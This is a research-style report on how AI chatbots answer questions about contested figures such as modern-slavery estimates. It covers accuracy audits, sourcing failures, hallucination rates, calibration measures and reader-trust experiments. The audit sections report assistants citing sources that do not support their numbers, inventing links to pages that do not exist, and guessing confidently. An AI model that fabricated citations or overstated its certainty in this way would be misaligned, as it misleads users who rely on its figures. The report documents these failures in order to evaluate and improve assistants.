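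Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test for *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*, published by the Media and Journalism Research Center. In 2025 they asked the free versions of eight chatbots for short descriptions of 30 topics in 15 countries, such as elections in Egypt and the caste system in India. One group of experts wrote a reference paragraph on each topic. Another group scored the chatbots' paragraphs from 1 to 5 for neutrality, factuality, balance and tone, and averaged the four scores.

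The averages were fairly high. Grok had the highest, at 4.59, followed by Gemini at 4.35 and ChatGPT at 4.10, while Meta AI had 3.63. But half of this score depends on style, so a paragraph with 5 for neutrality and tone but 3 for factuality and balance still averages 4. For factuality alone, the country averages ranged from about 3.75 to 4.38, with Brazil and Egypt highest.

Evaluators asked the questions in English and in local languages, but the researchers do not report scores by language. The study therefore cannot show whether a Spanish speaker gets worse answers than an English speaker. The researchers suggest that chatbots do better on countries with extensive coverage in English, but the high factuality scores for Brazil and Egypt do not fit this pattern very well.

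The chatbots often left out figures and dates that the experts considered important. On immigration to the UK, for example, they were cautious about specific numbers. In Argentina, they differed in how carefully they handled the disputed number of victims of the military dictatorship. That number is the closest parallel to slavery figures in any of these audits, but the researchers did not score its handling separately, and their topics did not include trafficking.

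### How often models guess

Leaving out a number is sometimes the right choice, particularly when a model does not know it. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test by a company that compares AI models, measures how often models guess instead. It consists of factual questions in fields such as law, health and business. The company calls its measure the "hallucination rate":

guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

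The guessing rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions a model did not answer correctly, so it can be much higher than the share of all answers that are wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, which has the highest overall score on the test, answered 79 per cent of the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 67, so it must have answered about 12 per cent wrongly. The remaining 9 per cent were partly right or not attempted. Its guessing rate is therefore 12 ÷ 21, or about 57 per cent.

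A model can have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8 per cent. If it knew the answers to only 10 questions in 100, it would give about 7 wrong answers and mostly decline the rest, so it would be safe to ask but not very useful.

Rates differ greatly among the leading models. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, had the lowest rate, 4 per cent. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51 per cent at maximum effort, down from 92 per cent for its predecessor.

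These results are for models answering from memory, so an assistant with web search may do better. They also come from questions with known answers, whereas nobody knows how many people are trafficked worldwide. If asked for that number, a model that tends to guess seems likely to give 50 million.

### Right numbers with the wrong definition

None of these audits scores definitions separately, although confusing modern slavery with trafficking is a common mistake. The figures for 1973 contain a probable example of this kind of error that the testers did not point out. Together, the four official quarterly changes amount to growth of 3.7 per cent between the last quarter of 1972 and the last quarter of 1973:

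1.049 × 1.002 × 0.991 × 0.996 ≈ 1.037

Google's search summary gave 3.7 per cent as one of its two figures for the fourth quarter. It had probably found growth since the same quarter a year earlier and presented it as growth since the previous quarter. Claude declined to answer, and so may have avoided a similar mistake. The testers think it declined because it found the right official page but looked at the yearly figures instead of the quarterly ones.

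Google's figure of 3.7 per cent and Perplexity's of 0.7 per cent both differ from the official −0.4, but comparing the numbers doesn't show why. Google's figure may have been accurate for what it measured, so a better source would not necessarily have corrected the discrepancy.

### Missing and wrong sources

The largest audit of sourcing is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages as having no issues, some issues or significant issues on each of several criteria.

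The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45 per cent of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 per cent, ahead of inaccuracy at 20 per cent and missing context at 14 per cent. Sourcing problems included answers that gave no sources, credited the wrong source, or cited sources that did not support them.

| Assistant | Answers with significant sourcing issues |
|---|---|
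| Gemini | 72% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| Copilot | 15% |
| Perplexity | 15% |

Gemini accounts for much of the problem. Without it, the overall figure would be about 18 per cent. It gave no link to a specific page in 42 per cent of its answers, and in 54 per cent it credited a source wrongly or in a way that readers could not check. For example, it attributed an explanation of the Los Angeles fires to CBC News, the Canadian broadcaster, but none of its five links led to CBC. An assistant can evidently give good answers with very poor sourcing, since Gemini had the second-highest average in the study by Dragomir and colleagues, which did not score sources, and was about as accurate as the other assistants in the EBU's test.

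The test may have encouraged this behaviour. Each question began with an instruction such as "Use CBC News sources where possible", and the EBU suspects that Gemini complied by mentioning the broadcaster without using its articles. Few people asking about slavery would add such an instruction, so the 72 per cent may overstate how often they would encounter the problem. Like Walk Free, the EBU also has an interest in its findings, though that does not make them wrong. It negotiates with technology companies for its members and calls for regulation of AI assistants, and its members' journalists did the rating.

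Gemini referred to the "expert consensus from the BBC News and other health authorities" on bird flu, as if the BBC were a health authority and not a news organisation reporting what such authorities find. An assistant could easily make the same mistake with slavery figures by crediting a newspaper with an estimate by the ILO, Walk Free and the IOM.

Assistants also refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5 per cent, compared with 3 per cent in the BBC's earlier study. The total includes some questions that broadcasters had added.

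In the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51 to 37 per cent in about six months, though Gemini's sourcing did not improve. The first round used paid versions of some assistants and the second used free ones, so the comparison may understate the progress.

The EBU does not appear to have repeated the study in 2026. At an event in Geneva that July, it called for greater accountability from AI companies. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reported on the event and cited the 45 and 31 per cent figures, which were based on answers that were by then more than a year old.

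A newer test of a different skill, challenging false claims, was more encouraging. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, gave six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions based on false propaganda. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claims, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. They might also challenge a question that assumes trafficking surges at the Super Bowl, though some misleading trafficking claims have appeared on official websites, which makes them harder to recognise.

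### Sources that do not support the claim

A link can make an unsupported figure look well researched. ChatGPT gave the Swiss broadcaster SRF a detailed answer about China's exports with two sources, neither of which contained many of its numbers. The journalist found the numbers almost impossible to check. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called such links "ceremonial citations". The EBU does not give a separate rate for them, so it is unclear how much of the 31 per cent they account for.

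Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all gave plausible links to pages that did not exist, including some on the broadcasters' own sites. Norway's NRK worried that readers would think it had removed an article. Other sources were real but irrelevant. Perplexity listed nine articles from the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer about renaming the Gulf of Mexico, but referred to only three. One of the other six was about a mumps outbreak in 2012.

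Perplexity also treated missing evidence as a denial. It found nothing on the website of the Georgian broadcaster GPB about Elon Musk making a Nazi salute, and concluded that "according to 1tv.ge, Elon Musk did not use the Nazi salute". The US government publishes no estimate of the prevalence of trafficking, and an assistant that made the same mistake would report that the country has little trafficking.

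### A test for slavery figures

Nobody appears to have published an audit of how assistants answer questions about slavery, trafficking or similar advocacy figures. Research on language models and modern slavery has instead produced tools such as *AIMSCheck* (2025), which helps people review companies' public statements about slavery in their supply chains. *Judging by the Rules* (2025), which presents another such tool, opens by claiming that modern slavery affects "over 50 million people" and credits the figure to Walk Free alone. The estimate is slightly under 50 million, and three organisations produced it.

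A suitable test could use 40 questions about the world total, its components, individual countries, quantities with no accepted estimate, and discredited claims such as an average age of 13 for entry into prostitution. The testers would first write down the acceptable answers, with the year, definition and producer of each figure, and ask both a producer and a critic of the estimates to review the answers. They would then ask the main assistants each question in several languages, without requesting particular sources. Two people who did not know which assistant had written an answer would check it for each of the four failures and open every link. They would record missing figures separately, since leaving a figure out may be right for some questions and unhelpful for others. The testers would also ask about ordinary official statistics, to see whether assistants make more mistakes with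 slavery figures.

Other studies have already used parts of this design. The Open Data Institute tested leading models on more than 22,000 invented questions about British public services, matched to answers on the government's website. *Does the Citation Matter?*, a 2026 audit of Google's AI summaries on medical questions, separates the quality of a citation, its support for the answer and the accuracy of the answer. Slavery figures have no single authoritative website, so preparing a set of acceptable answers would take more work.

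The testers would have to repeat each question, because an assistant that is usually right can still be wrong on a given day. If it gets a question wrong with probability *p* each time, the chance of seeing at least one error in *k* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If an assistant answers a question wrongly 20 per cent of the time, a single run has a 20 per cent chance of revealing the error, while ten runs have an 89 per cent chance. Ten runs of 40 questions would produce 400 answers per assistant. If these were independent, the margin of error for an error rate of 20 per cent would be about 4 percentage points. But ten answers to the same question tend to be similar, and if they were always identical, the margin would be about 12 points, the same as for 40 answers. Once the testers have enough runs to see how much the answers vary, adding questions would improve the estimate more than adding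 runs.

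## What calibration means for a number that cannot be checked

An assistant is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence should be correct. Researchers can measure this only over many answers, and only if they know the correct ones. Nobody knows how many people are in modern slavery. No future count will reveal the number, because most victims are hidden and the estimate is for 2021, which nobody can now survey.

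### Measuring calibration with known answers

Suppose that an assistant answers 100 factual questions and gives its confidence in each answer.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 10 points |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0 points |
| 50% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 10 points |

The usual summary of such a table is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps and gives larger groups more weight:

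expected calibration error = sum over groups of (answers in the group ÷ all answers) × |share right − average stated confidence|

0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 7 percentage points

This measure ignores the direction of each gap. The assistant in the example is too sure of its 90 per cent answers and not sure enough of its 50 per cent ones. To find out which tendency is stronger, researchers subtract overall accuracy from average confidence, here 76 − 73 = 3 points of overconfidence. An assistant can also have a low calibration error without being useful. If it attached "73 per cent" to every answer, its error would be zero, but users could not tell which answers to trust.

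*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88 per cent, and 79 per cent of their answers were right. They were most overconfident on hard questions and tended to be underconfident on easy ones. In one set, they had to guess the age at which an American of a given sex and minimum age would die, and state the probability that the guess was within a given margin. For a margin of one year, their average stated probability was 34.2 per cent, while the true probability was 9.6 per cent.

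The models in that test date from 2025 or earlier. Those designed to reason at length before answering already had an average calibration error of 3.7 points on the lifespan questions, compared with 15.0 for the others. The researchers could score the answers because official life tables give the probabilities, but no equivalent exists for modern slavery.

### Three claims in one number

An assistant that answers "49.6 million" may be making three different claims, and each deserves its own level of confidence.

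| Claim | How to check it | Confidence it deserves |
|---|---|---|
| ILO, Walk Free and IOM published this figure | Open their report | Nearly complete |
| The true number is within a stated range of it | No direct check exists | Low for a narrow range, higher for a wide one |
| The figure means what the user takes it to mean | Compare the question with the definition | High if the user asked about forced labour and forced marriage in 2021, very low if the user asked about trafficking |

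If the assistant adds that it is "95 per cent sure", the user cannot tell whether it means that the figure was published or that the figure is accurate to within a million. The percentage would be too low for the first claim and far too high for the second.

An assistant can be well calibrated about what a report says and badly calibrated about the true number. For example, it might report 100 published prevalence estimates with 98 per cent confidence and get 98 of them right. With each estimate, it might also give a range that it is 95 per cent sure contains the true value, when only 40 of the ranges do. An evaluator who compares its answers with the published reports will find perfect calibration and miss the 55-point gap between its confidence in the ranges and their accuracy. Automatic tests are prone to this mistake because published figures are easier to look up than true ones.

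The third claim partly concerns what the user means by "slavery". The assistant cannot see this, but it can make a misunderstanding less likely by stating what the figure counts. A numerical range cannot replace that statement. "Between 30 and 80 million trafficking victims" sounds cautious but still misreports what the producers measured.

### What can stand in for the truth

Evaluators who want to test the second claim need a substitute for the true number. The best candidate is an independent survey, particularly in a country that had none before. They would ask the assistant for a range first and compare it with the result afterwards. But the survey would have errors of its own. If an estimate and a survey have independent errors with typical sizes σ₁ and σ₂, the typical gap between them is

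√(σ₁² + σ₂²)

For example, if the estimate is typically wrong by 3 people per thousand and the survey by 4, the two will typically differ by 5. A perfectly calibrated 95 per cent range for the true rate would therefore miss the survey result more than 5 per cent of the time, so evaluators should allow for the extra misses.

Errors that both surveys share are a worse problem, because they do not show up in the gap between the results. If both surveys ask the same twelve questions and respondents misunderstand them in the same way, the results will agree and both will be wrong. Walby and Francis's alternative total of 65.3 million is not an independent check, because it relies on the same surveys.

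Evaluators could also ask the producers of the estimates and their critics, separately, what range they consider plausible. Comparing an assistant's range with theirs would show whether it reflects informed opinion, though not whether that opinion is right. Michael and colleagues point out that people's confidence is notoriously badly calibrated too, so it would make sense to test the experts first on similar questions with known answers. Seymour and Silverman, for example, think the global totals indicate an order of magnitude, but they do not give a range.

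Readers can check whether an assistant's probabilities are consistent without knowing the true number. If it gives probabilities that the number is below 30 million, between 30 and 60 million, and above 60 million, they must add up to 100 per cent, or at least one of them is wrong. Models have failed similar tests badly. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports models' confidence in the four options of a multiple-choice question, of which only one could be right. When the options were presented as the model's own answers, the confidence figures added up to between 198 and 315 per cent on average, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. When the same options appeared to come from the user, the totals were 135 to 243 per cent. Even probabilities that add up to 100 per cent may still be far from the truth.

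### Why a new edition is a poor test

Later revisions seem the most natural substitute for a direct check. They work for economic growth because statisticians who revise the figure for early 1973 measure the same quantity again with better data. The 2022 edition of the Global Estimates does not provide this kind of check, because it gave a number for a new year and did not re-estimate the old one.

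A later estimate can be a misleading check on an earlier range if the definition has changed. Suppose that in 2012 an assistant had put a range of 17 to 26 million around the ILO's estimate of 20.9 million people in forced labour. The forced labour figure published in 2017 was 24.9 million, which is inside the range. The headline figure that year was 40.3 million, which would make the range look far too narrow, but it also counted forced marriage.

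Evaluators can correct for that change by comparing only forced labour, but they cannot fully correct for the longer questionnaire behind the 2022 edition. It probably broadened what counted as forced labour in practice, although the formal definition stayed the same. A range that missed the second estimate might therefore have been good for what the first survey measured.

A new edition can also make an assistant look better calibrated than it is. If the weight that the producers give to self-reports makes the estimates too high, and they keep that weight, the next edition would also be too high and would seem to confirm the previous figure that the assistant trusted. Evaluators could explicitly ask for a forecast of the next published total, which they can check once it appears. That would test how well the assistant predicts what the producers will publish, which is closer to the first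 claim than to the second.

### Scoring a range

If evaluators only counted how often ranges contain the truth, an assistant could get a perfect score by always answering "between zero and eight billion". The interval score prevents this by charging for width as well as for misses. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) recommends it for forecasts of disease, and the same formula works for any estimate. For a range from *l* to *u*,

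interval score = (*u* − *l*) + (2 ÷ α) × (distance from the range to the true value, or zero if the range contains it)

Lower scores are better. The stated chance of a miss is α, which is 0.05 for a 95 per cent range. That makes 2 ÷ α equal to 40, so every million by which the range misses adds as much to the score as 40 million of extra width.

The table compares a narrow range and a wide one, both stated with 95 per cent confidence. The true number is unknown, so the table uses three possible values for it.

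| If the true number were | Score for 48 to 51 million | Score for 30 to 80 million |
|---|---|---|
| 49.6 million | 3 | 50 |
| 65.3 million | 3 + 40 × 14.3 = 575 | 50 |
| 25 million | 3 + 40 × 23 = 923 | 50 + 40 × 5 = 250 |

The narrow range scores better only if the true number is between about 46.8 and 52.2 million. If the only possibilities were 49.6 and 65.3 million, an assistant would have to be at least 92 per cent sure of 49.6 million to justify choosing the narrow range. That much confidence would be hard to defend, given how much the estimate depends on conventions and missing countries.

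The score also rewards honesty. Suppose an assistant considers raising the top of its range by one million. The extra width always adds 1 to the score, but the change subtracts 40 if the true number lies well above the top. Raising the top improves the expected score if the assistant believes the chance of this is more than 1 in 40, or 2.5 per cent. The same reasoning applies at the bottom. The assistant therefore does best by leaving out exactly 2.5 per cent of the probability at each end, as a central 95 per cent range should. Exaggerating or hiding doubt makes the expected score worse.

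*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) applies the score to the logarithms of the numbers, so an error by a factor of two gets the same penalty whether the number is in the thousands or the millions. This version suits figures whose order of magnitude critics dispute, and it lets evaluators combine questions about global and national figures.

### How often models' ranges contain the truth

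Evaluators can also test models on similar quantities with known answers and assume that the models behave the same way on slavery figures. In the closest test, *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), Hobor, Brcic and colleagues asked 11 models for estimates and 95 per cent ranges on 400 questions, many about the prevalence of health conditions. The researchers calculated the answers from survey and other data, choosing statistics that published sources did not state directly. The models' ranges contained the right answer only 9 to 44 per cent of the time.

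Larger models did better, with Claude Opus 4.5 reaching 42.6 per cent and the smaller Haiku 4.5 only 9.5. Longer reasoning made no consistent difference. In a small additional trial, web search made the estimates worse overall, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's typical error more than doubled. Some misses may have come from unclear definitions rather than overconfidence. One sample question, on the percentage of Germans who are "extremely high in Conscientiousness", does not define "extremely high".

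Other tests used different kinds of quantities. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) gave small models estimation puzzles, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Qin and Andriushchenko asked 11 larger models to forecast numbers in the news and let them search an archive of articles. *CausalDS* (2026) asked models, including newer ones, to estimate from data how much one thing affects another.

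| Test | Stated coverage | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | 99% | about 65% on average |
| Hobor and colleagues | 95% | 9 to 44% |
| *CausalDS* (GPT-6 Astra) | 95% | 46% |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | 90% | 61.5 to 79.1% |

The tests differ too much for the table to rank the models, but every result falls well short of the stated level. Asking for more certainty does not necessarily help. In the test by Epstein and colleagues, GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the answer 63 per cent of the time when it was asked for 90 per cent certainty, and 64 per cent when it was asked for 99. Qin and Andriushchenko found that coverage fell as the numbers grew. For most models, it was above 80 per cent for answers between 1 and 10 but below 65 per cent for answers over 100,000, which would include the global slavery figure.

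A range can be too narrow even when its central estimate is reasonable. In *CausalDS*, this was true of about 72 per cent of the ranges that missed. But models may also have little information about the quantity. Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OpenEstimate*, calculated that the estimates of six leading models were worth about as much as five observations from the underlying data, which is usually too few to justify a range of plus or minus 1 per cent.

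A technique called conformal prediction can correct ranges that are consistently too narrow. In the version that Hobor and colleagues used, researchers take questions with known answers and divide each of the model's errors by the width of its range. They then find the number *q* that is large enough to cover about 95 per cent of these ratios:

corrected range = estimate ± *q* × width of the original range

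If an assistant gives 49.6 million with a range of 45 to 55 million and *q* is 2, the corrected range is 49.6 ± 20, or about 30 to 70 million. The correction brought coverage close to 95 per cent for most models and subjects in the study. But it works only if the new question resembles those used to find *q*, and estimating a hidden crime is far harder than estimating the share of Americans who have smoked 100 cigarettes. Even the corrected range could be too narrow for modern slavery, and nobody could confirm that from the correction itself.

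### Whether models' words match their confidence

Assistants usually express doubt in words such as "probably" or "around" instead of percentages. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) examined whether 13 models use such words consistently. The study estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by asking the model the same question repeatedly and counting how many of the other answers did not contradict that sentence. It then averaged this confidence for each phrase, such as "I think", separately for 11 sets of questions. A model might use "perhaps" differently from people, but the word would still be informative if the model always used it at about the same level of confidence.

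The average confidence behind a phrase on one set of questions predicted the model's confidence on new questions from the same set to within 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. On other sets, the typical error was 12 to 29 points. Models ranked their phrases in a fairly consistent order across sets, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When unhedged sentences were left out, the correlation between Qwen3-32B's rankings on different sets fell from 0.88 to 0.27. So whether a model hedges may be informative, but its choice of hedge is much less so.

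If confidence is measured by how often a model repeats an answer, a model that has memorised the slavery estimate of "49.6 million" will score almost 100 per cent, because it will give that number nearly every time. That score is appropriate for the claim that the producers published the figure, but it does not measure how close the figure is to the truth. A model trained to match its words to this score would not learn to hedge.

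Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled the probabilities that people attach to 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase, and used them to interpret the hedges of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. The hedges helped to distinguish right answers from wrong ones in seven of eight tests, but in the eighth, on school mathematics, GPT-4o's hedges were worse than chance. Models also often used words such as "possible" with much less doubt than people attach to them. The researchers can correct for this by fitting new values for each model, but ordinary users don't have those values.

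Averages over hundreds of ratings also hide disagreement among readers. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier research finding that people vary considerably in how they interpret words such as "likely". Even consistent wording would therefore leave readers with different impressions. Readers may also miss a model's uncertainty altogether. In the experiments reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people who read models' ordinary explanations generally thought the answers were more accurate than they were, and their judgements were much worse calibrated than the models' own confidence.

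### Explaining where the uncertainty comes from

A percentage or a hedge doesn't tell the reader why an answer is uncertain. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, developed a system called CLUE that tries to do so. It takes a claim and two or three pieces of evidence, and a language model decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. The system measures the model's uncertainty by the entropy of the three probabilities:

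uncertainty = −sum of *P* × log *P*

Probabilities of 98, 1 and 1 per cent give an uncertainty of 0.11, while three equal probabilities give the maximum of 1.10. The system then uses the model's internal activity to find pairs of passages that strongly influenced the verdict. Another model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. Finally, the first model writes an explanation of how the three most important pairs affected its certainty.

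The researchers tested the explanations by inserting random words into the claims and evidence, then checking whether the explanations tended to mention the words that had changed the model's uncertainty most. Explanations from a simple prompt mentioned those words less often than words with little effect. CLUE's explanations mentioned them more often, but the correlation was only 0.10 at best, where 1 is perfect.

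The human evaluation is weaker evidence for CLUE than it looks. Twelve people ranked three explanations of each claim, one from the simple prompt and two from versions of CLUE. A CLUE explanation ranked first for overall quality 68 per cent of the time, but random ranking would have produced 67 per cent because two of the three explanations came from CLUE. CLUE did somewhat better on helpfulness, at 73 per cent.

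For slavery figures, such a system could report that one source gives 49.6 million and another 65.3 million because they use different victim records. But the researchers designed it to explain conflicts in the evidence, not gaps. It would probably omit the lack of a forced labour survey in China, a major source of uncertainty, unless a retrieved document discussed it.

### How ranges and hedges affect readers' trust

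Producers and journalists often fear that the public will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. Everyone saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. One group also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and another read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be "somewhat higher or lower".

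Average trust in the number, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 4.52 when no uncertainty was mentioned, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. The small drop with the range could have been chance, but the drop with the statement was too large for that. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* pools the results of the four online experiments, as shown below. The effects are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

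| Effect on | Figure with a range | Figure with a verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The verbal statement reduced trust more than the range did, partly because it raised more doubt. That does not seem to be the whole explanation, because trust in the number fell by about 0.63 units for each unit of perceived uncertainty with the verbal statement, compared with 0.35 with the range. A range puts limits on how wrong a figure might be, whereas "somewhat higher or lower" leaves readers to imagine those limits.

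Readers who saw a number hedged with a single word, as in "an estimated 116,000" or "around 101,000", did not regard it as any less certain than readers who saw the number alone. An assistant that answers "around 50 million" has therefore probably not conveyed that the figure is uncertain.

The fourth experiment is the most relevant to contested statistics, because it used migration from the European Union to the UK. A range of 68,000 to 132,000 around a figure of 101,000 did not significantly reduce trust, but a verbal statement of uncertainty reduced it by 0.42 standard deviations. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the number less in every version, but they did not react differently to the uncertainty. A later test used a range in a live BBC News article on unemployment, with 1,531 readers. Readers noticed the uncertainty slightly, and their trust did not change.

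In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the design with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17 per cent of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10 to 34 per cent lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on the seven-point scale, and a verbal statement lowered it by 0.26. Only the verbal statement lowered trust in the source, by 0.12 points. The results agree well with the earlier ones, but the replication is not fully independent because three of the four original researchers took part.

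These findings are reassuring for anyone who wants to publish a range, but a range can preserve trust without leading readers to trust the number the right amount. In a second study by Kerr and colleagues, with 2,309 people in the UK, adding a range to a figure for current daily deaths left trust intact but did not change how uncertain people thought the figure was. Many readers may have ignored the range. In the second experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, doubling or halving the width of the range did not significantly change perceived uncertainty. Readers may therefore react in much the same way to a range of 48 to 51 million as to one of 30 to 80 million unless the answer explains which is wide and why.

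The experiments also tested only direct uncertainty, Kerr and colleagues' term for uncertainty about the number itself. Much of the doubt about slavery figures is indirect, meaning it concerns the quality of the evidence behind the number. Some surveys are missing, for example, and researchers have to guess how far to trust self-reports. The producers' interval of 15.6 to 16.4 million for adult forced labour leaves out most of this indirect uncertainty. If the results above carry over, an assistant that quoted the interval would keep readers' trust while making the estimate seem more precise than it is.

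### Readers of AI answers

Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments with an AI assistant giving a contested statistic and a range. The nearest studies concern fact-checks and other decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises earlier work in which hedging made users less confident and less likely to accept an AI system's answers, without making their decisions more accurate. Users doubted right answers as well as wrong ones, much as models told to check statistics began treating sound figures as doubtful along with unsound ones.

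*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) gave 208 people eight AI fact-checks each and asked them to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. All participants saw a certainty score and could open two pieces of evidence. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty written with the CLUE method. Participants overwhelmingly named the evidence as the most useful information, whether or not the system was right. Although the researchers had removed the sources' names, participants still tried to work out how reliable the sources were.

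Explaining the uncertainty did not make people less confident in their decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to report further results from the same experiment, gives average confidence of 5.78 out of 7 with uncertainty explanations, 5.70 with verdict explanations and 5.78 with neither. People who read the uncertainty explanations were almost as confident when the system was wrong (5.76) as when it was right (5.80).

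Putting the evidence one click away may have encouraged people to use it. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier study in which the sources were links to other websites, and participants opened any of them only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. Detailed displays of uncertainty can discourage further checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw uncertainty marked for individual relations within an answer clicked fewer links, did fewer web searches and reported relying more on the AI system. Marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the system more often. Only the relation-by-relation display and a single rating for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers.

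## What a sound answer contains, with worked examples

AI developers publish rules for how their models should behave, and statistical authorities publish rules for quoting figures. These rules are general, but together they settle much of what an answer about modern slavery should contain. They leave open how much doubt to express and sometimes whether to give a number.

### What the developers ask of their models

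In January 2026, Anthropic announced a new constitution for its Claude models, a long description of how it wants them to behave that it also uses in training. Anthropic wants Claude to meet "high standards of honesty", and it generally ranks ethical conduct, which includes honesty, above helpfulness when the two conflict. It mostly explains its reasons instead of setting fixed rules, because a model can apply a rule badly in a situation the rule's writers did not foresee. For example, the rule "Add a warning to every slavery statistic" would help a user who wants to compare two years, but would only distract one who asks which organisations produced the estimate.

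Anthropic also wants Claude to speak frankly and to treat users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". That counts against withholding a disputed estimate to protect the user.

OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised it around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Objectivity remains a strong default. Users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. It should therefore give the same number to a user who sounds like a campaigner as to one who sounds like a sceptic.

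In August, OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). The question "Why are 50 million people being trafficked?" contains such a premise.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character, and objects that many of OpenAI's new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A slavery estimate is a difficult case because a model can be sure who published the figure without knowing how accurate it is. An instruction to be truthful about uncertainty does not settle whether the answer should express the model's confidence about the source or its uncertainty about the figure, or at what length.

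Neither company claims that its models always behave as described. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI published in March 2026 to measure how well models follow the Spec. The documents are evidence of what the developers intend, but audits of real answers are better evidence of what users get.

### What a statistics code adds

The UK Statistics Authority's *Code of Practice for Statistics* (2025) says that public bodies quoting figures should not cherry-pick them, take them out of context or place "undue certainty" on them. They should explain the key limitations, make clear where the figures come from and take steps to prevent misinterpretation.

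The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Standards for the Public Use of Statistics, Data and Wider Analysis* applies these requirements to public bodies in the UK, including their press releases, social media posts and speeches. The requirements do not bind newspapers, campaign groups or AI companies, but the authority invites anyone to apply the principles behind them, and specifically mentions charities and companies.

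Under the Code, an accurate statement can still be misleading if it conveys something that the wider evidence would not support. For example, "The estimate of modern slavery rose by 9.3 million between 2016 and 2021" is accurate, but it misleads when given alone in reply to a question about whether the problem has grown, because the user will take it as a yes.

The most helpful passage on caveats is a warning to producers not to leave out information about quality or methods if the omission could cause a misinterpretation or a wrong decision. A caveat therefore belongs in an answer if a reader without it would probably believe or do something different. For example, an answer about the world total needs to state that the figure includes forced marriage, but not that Gallup's interviewers chose households along random routes.

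The authority tells public bodies to use the latest and most reliable official statistics where possible, but this practice transfers less well to AI assistants. Language models already tend to favour government sources, and an official statistic is useful only if it measures what the user asked about. The latest official figures on modern slavery in the UK, for example, count referrals rather than victims.

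### Four policies for a disputed number

An assistant could handle a disputed estimate in at least four ways.

| Policy | Answer to "How many people are in modern slavery?" |
|---|---|
| Headline figure with its source | "49.6 million, according to the ILO, Walk Free and the IOM." |
| Figure with a range and the main dispute | "49.6 million, but the true number could be anywhere from X to Y, because researchers disagree about the method." |
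| Order of magnitude | "Tens of millions." |
| No number | "Nobody knows, so I can't give you a figure." |

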